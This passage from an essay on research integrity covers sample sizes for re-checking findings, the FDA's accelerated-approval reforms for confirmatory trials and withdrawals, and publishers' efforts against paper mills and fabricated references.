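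Detecting the faults has led to few corrections or retractions so far. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers remained uncorrected, which leaves about 45 corrected or retracted.

### How many findings to re-check

If a share *p* of findings is defective, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no defective finding is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, that figure has to fall to 5%, which requires

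*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up.

| Share of findings that are defective | Random re-checks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 277 (fabricated references, early 2026) | 829 |
| 1 in 2,828 (fabricated references, 2023) | 8,471 |

A journal could re-check 59 papers in a year by doing five a month. It would need only 45 if it had published 100 papers in total. If re-checking catches only 70% of defects, *p* falls from 5% to 3.5% and the required sample grows to 85. For faults as rare as fabricated references, sampling makes little sense when software can check every paper.

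A sample with no failures can still come from a journal that has defective findings. If 4% of a journal's findings are defective, a re-check of 59 has a 9% chance of finding no failures. A single failure is also hard to interpret, because one in 59 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%. Detecting a trend takes much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, a journal would have to re-check about 435 findings before the rise and 435 after it.

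A random sample will also usually miss the worst errors if they are rare. In the earlier example of an institution with 1,000 findings, an error in any of ten findings would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and on average one of those ten was wrong. A random sample of 59 has only a 6% chance of including it. The institution should re-check all ten and use random sampling for the rest, though this will still miss any error that the re-check can't detect.

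People should also confirm each failure before anyone publishes a failure rate. *Six Times the Rate*, from the newsletter Applied Symbiotic Intelligence, describes an audit of 300 submissions to the AI conference ICLR by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software. The software flagged 90 papers for citations that didn't seem to exist, and people confirmed 50 of them. If GPTZero chose the papers at random, the true share of submissions with nonexistent citations was probably between 13% and 21%, well below the 30% flagged by the software.

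### Making exceptions expire

Each of NASA's waivers covered a single flight, and the booster manager kept granting new ones. An expiry date therefore does little good if the person who granted an exception can renew it on the same evidence. Renewal should require new evidence and a decision by someone else, and people higher up should know how many times an exception has been renewed.

Accelerated approval tests this idea on a large scale, because the company must complete a confirmatory trial after the drug goes on sale. For years many companies finished late. Precision Medicine Online's *With new authorities, FDA continuing to balance access, uncertainty* cites an analysis of 104 drugs whose confirmatory trials were unfinished in late 2022. On average, those trials were well past their planned completion dates. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval* notes that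 part of the reason is that it's difficult to recruit patients once a drug is on sale.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it approves the drug. By the date of approval, the FDA must also set the conditions for any trial it requires, according to *A change of pace*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The law also simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug whose benefit the company fails to confirm. Approval still doesn't lapse automatically, because the FDA has to start the procedure and the company can appeal. In the European Union, by contrast, a conditional approval lasts one year unless regulators renew it.

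The FDA's power to demand that confirmatory trials start early seems to have worked. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that of 11 new drugs and biologics that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten had confirmatory studies underway or complete when approved. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. In March 2024 the FDA turned down two applications from Regeneron for a lymphoma drug because of the state of its confirmatory trials. An earlier start should help, since *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials begun before approval finished sooner. But companies with more promising drugs may start their trials earlier, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

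The new law may deserve only part of the credit. In MPR News' *FDA has new leverage over companies looking for a quicker drug approval* (2023), Rachel Sherman, a former senior FDA official, said the agency had always been able to require companies to start trials early but had seldom done so. A definition of "underway" also matters, because without one a company could enrol a single patient and say its trial qualified. *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the FDA proposed guidance on this in January 2025.

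The evidence on withdrawals is weaker. The FDA first used its new powers in February 2024 against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, according to RAPS, but the drug's maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021. Among cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. But most of that period came before the reform, and drugs approved late in the period had not been on the market long enough for a withdrawal to take 9.9 years.

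The same study, by Ian Liu and colleagues, shows why a completed trial is not enough. McKnight's Senior Living reports that, of the 46 cancer drug uses the team could follow for more than five years, the FDA converted 63% to regular approval, 22% were withdrawn and 15% were still pending. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in the confirmatory trial. On these figures, at least nine of the 46 won regular approval without showing a benefit in that trial. A follow-up requirement can therefore be formally met while the standard of evidence behind it falls.

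Doctors can react to a failed trial faster than the regulator. The ASCO Post's *Patterns in oncology drug use after accelerated approval is withdrawn* describes a study in which accelerated approvals for cancer drugs were withdrawn one to 47 months after a failed trial was published. Doctors prescribed the drugs less once the results were published, so a rule that makes companies publish promptly would protect some patients even if withdrawal is slow.

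The reform has been most effective before approval, when a company still needs something from the FDA and loses sales every month that it hasn't started its trial. After approval, the FDA has to withdraw a product that patients and doctors may want to keep. Editors and funders can likewise ask for evidence before they publish or pay, and funders can hold back part of a grant until the follow-up work is finished.

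### What publishers have done about paper mills

Publishers face the same difficulty with papers they have already published. Hindawi made a huge effort in 2023, retracting more than 8,000 papers, but fraud has been growing faster than retractions. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill papers was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of retracted papers was doubling every 3.3 years. At those rates, suspected papers more than quadruple in the time retractions take to double.

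News of a retraction also reaches too few readers. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined more than 13,000 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and only about 5% acknowledged the retraction. Topaz and colleagues suggest adding integrity warnings to a paper's record in indexes such as PubMed, so that the warnings reach readers and software before they cite the paper. They recommend a retraction or correction when fabricated references undermine a paper's conclusions. Retracting every paper with even one fabricated reference would remove some sound findings.

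Screening before publication is more promising, but a paper mill can send one manuscript to several publishers, and each sees only its own copy. STM, the publishers' trade association, therefore runs a shared service called the Integrity Hub, which checks for duplicate submissions and other signs of a mill. When Wiley tried its own detection software on hundreds of journals, the software flagged more than a tenth of submissions. These flags show that publishers are screening more closely, but they don't measure how many fraudulent papers publishers miss or how many of the rejected ones later appear elsewhere.

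Topaz and colleagues also want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. Every journal could afford this, and it would stop many honest authors from publishing a chatbot's mistakes. But a paper mill can run the same software before it submits, then correct the references and leave the invented data alone. A fall in fabricated references would therefore not by itself show that publishers had restored the standard. Publishers would still need to ask for raw data from a random sample of papers.

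Excluding repeat offenders works best if publishers look at editors as well as authors, who can be replaced or given new names. At *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues found that 45 editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but about 30% of those it later retracted. Removing a few editors could do more than banning hundreds of authors. Some editors may work in fields that paper mills target, so the figures alone don't prove that any one editor was dishonest. Before removing an editor, a publisher should re-check a sample of the editor's decisions and hear the editor's explanation. If it then removes the editor, it should tell other publishers why, or the editor may do the same work for one of them.
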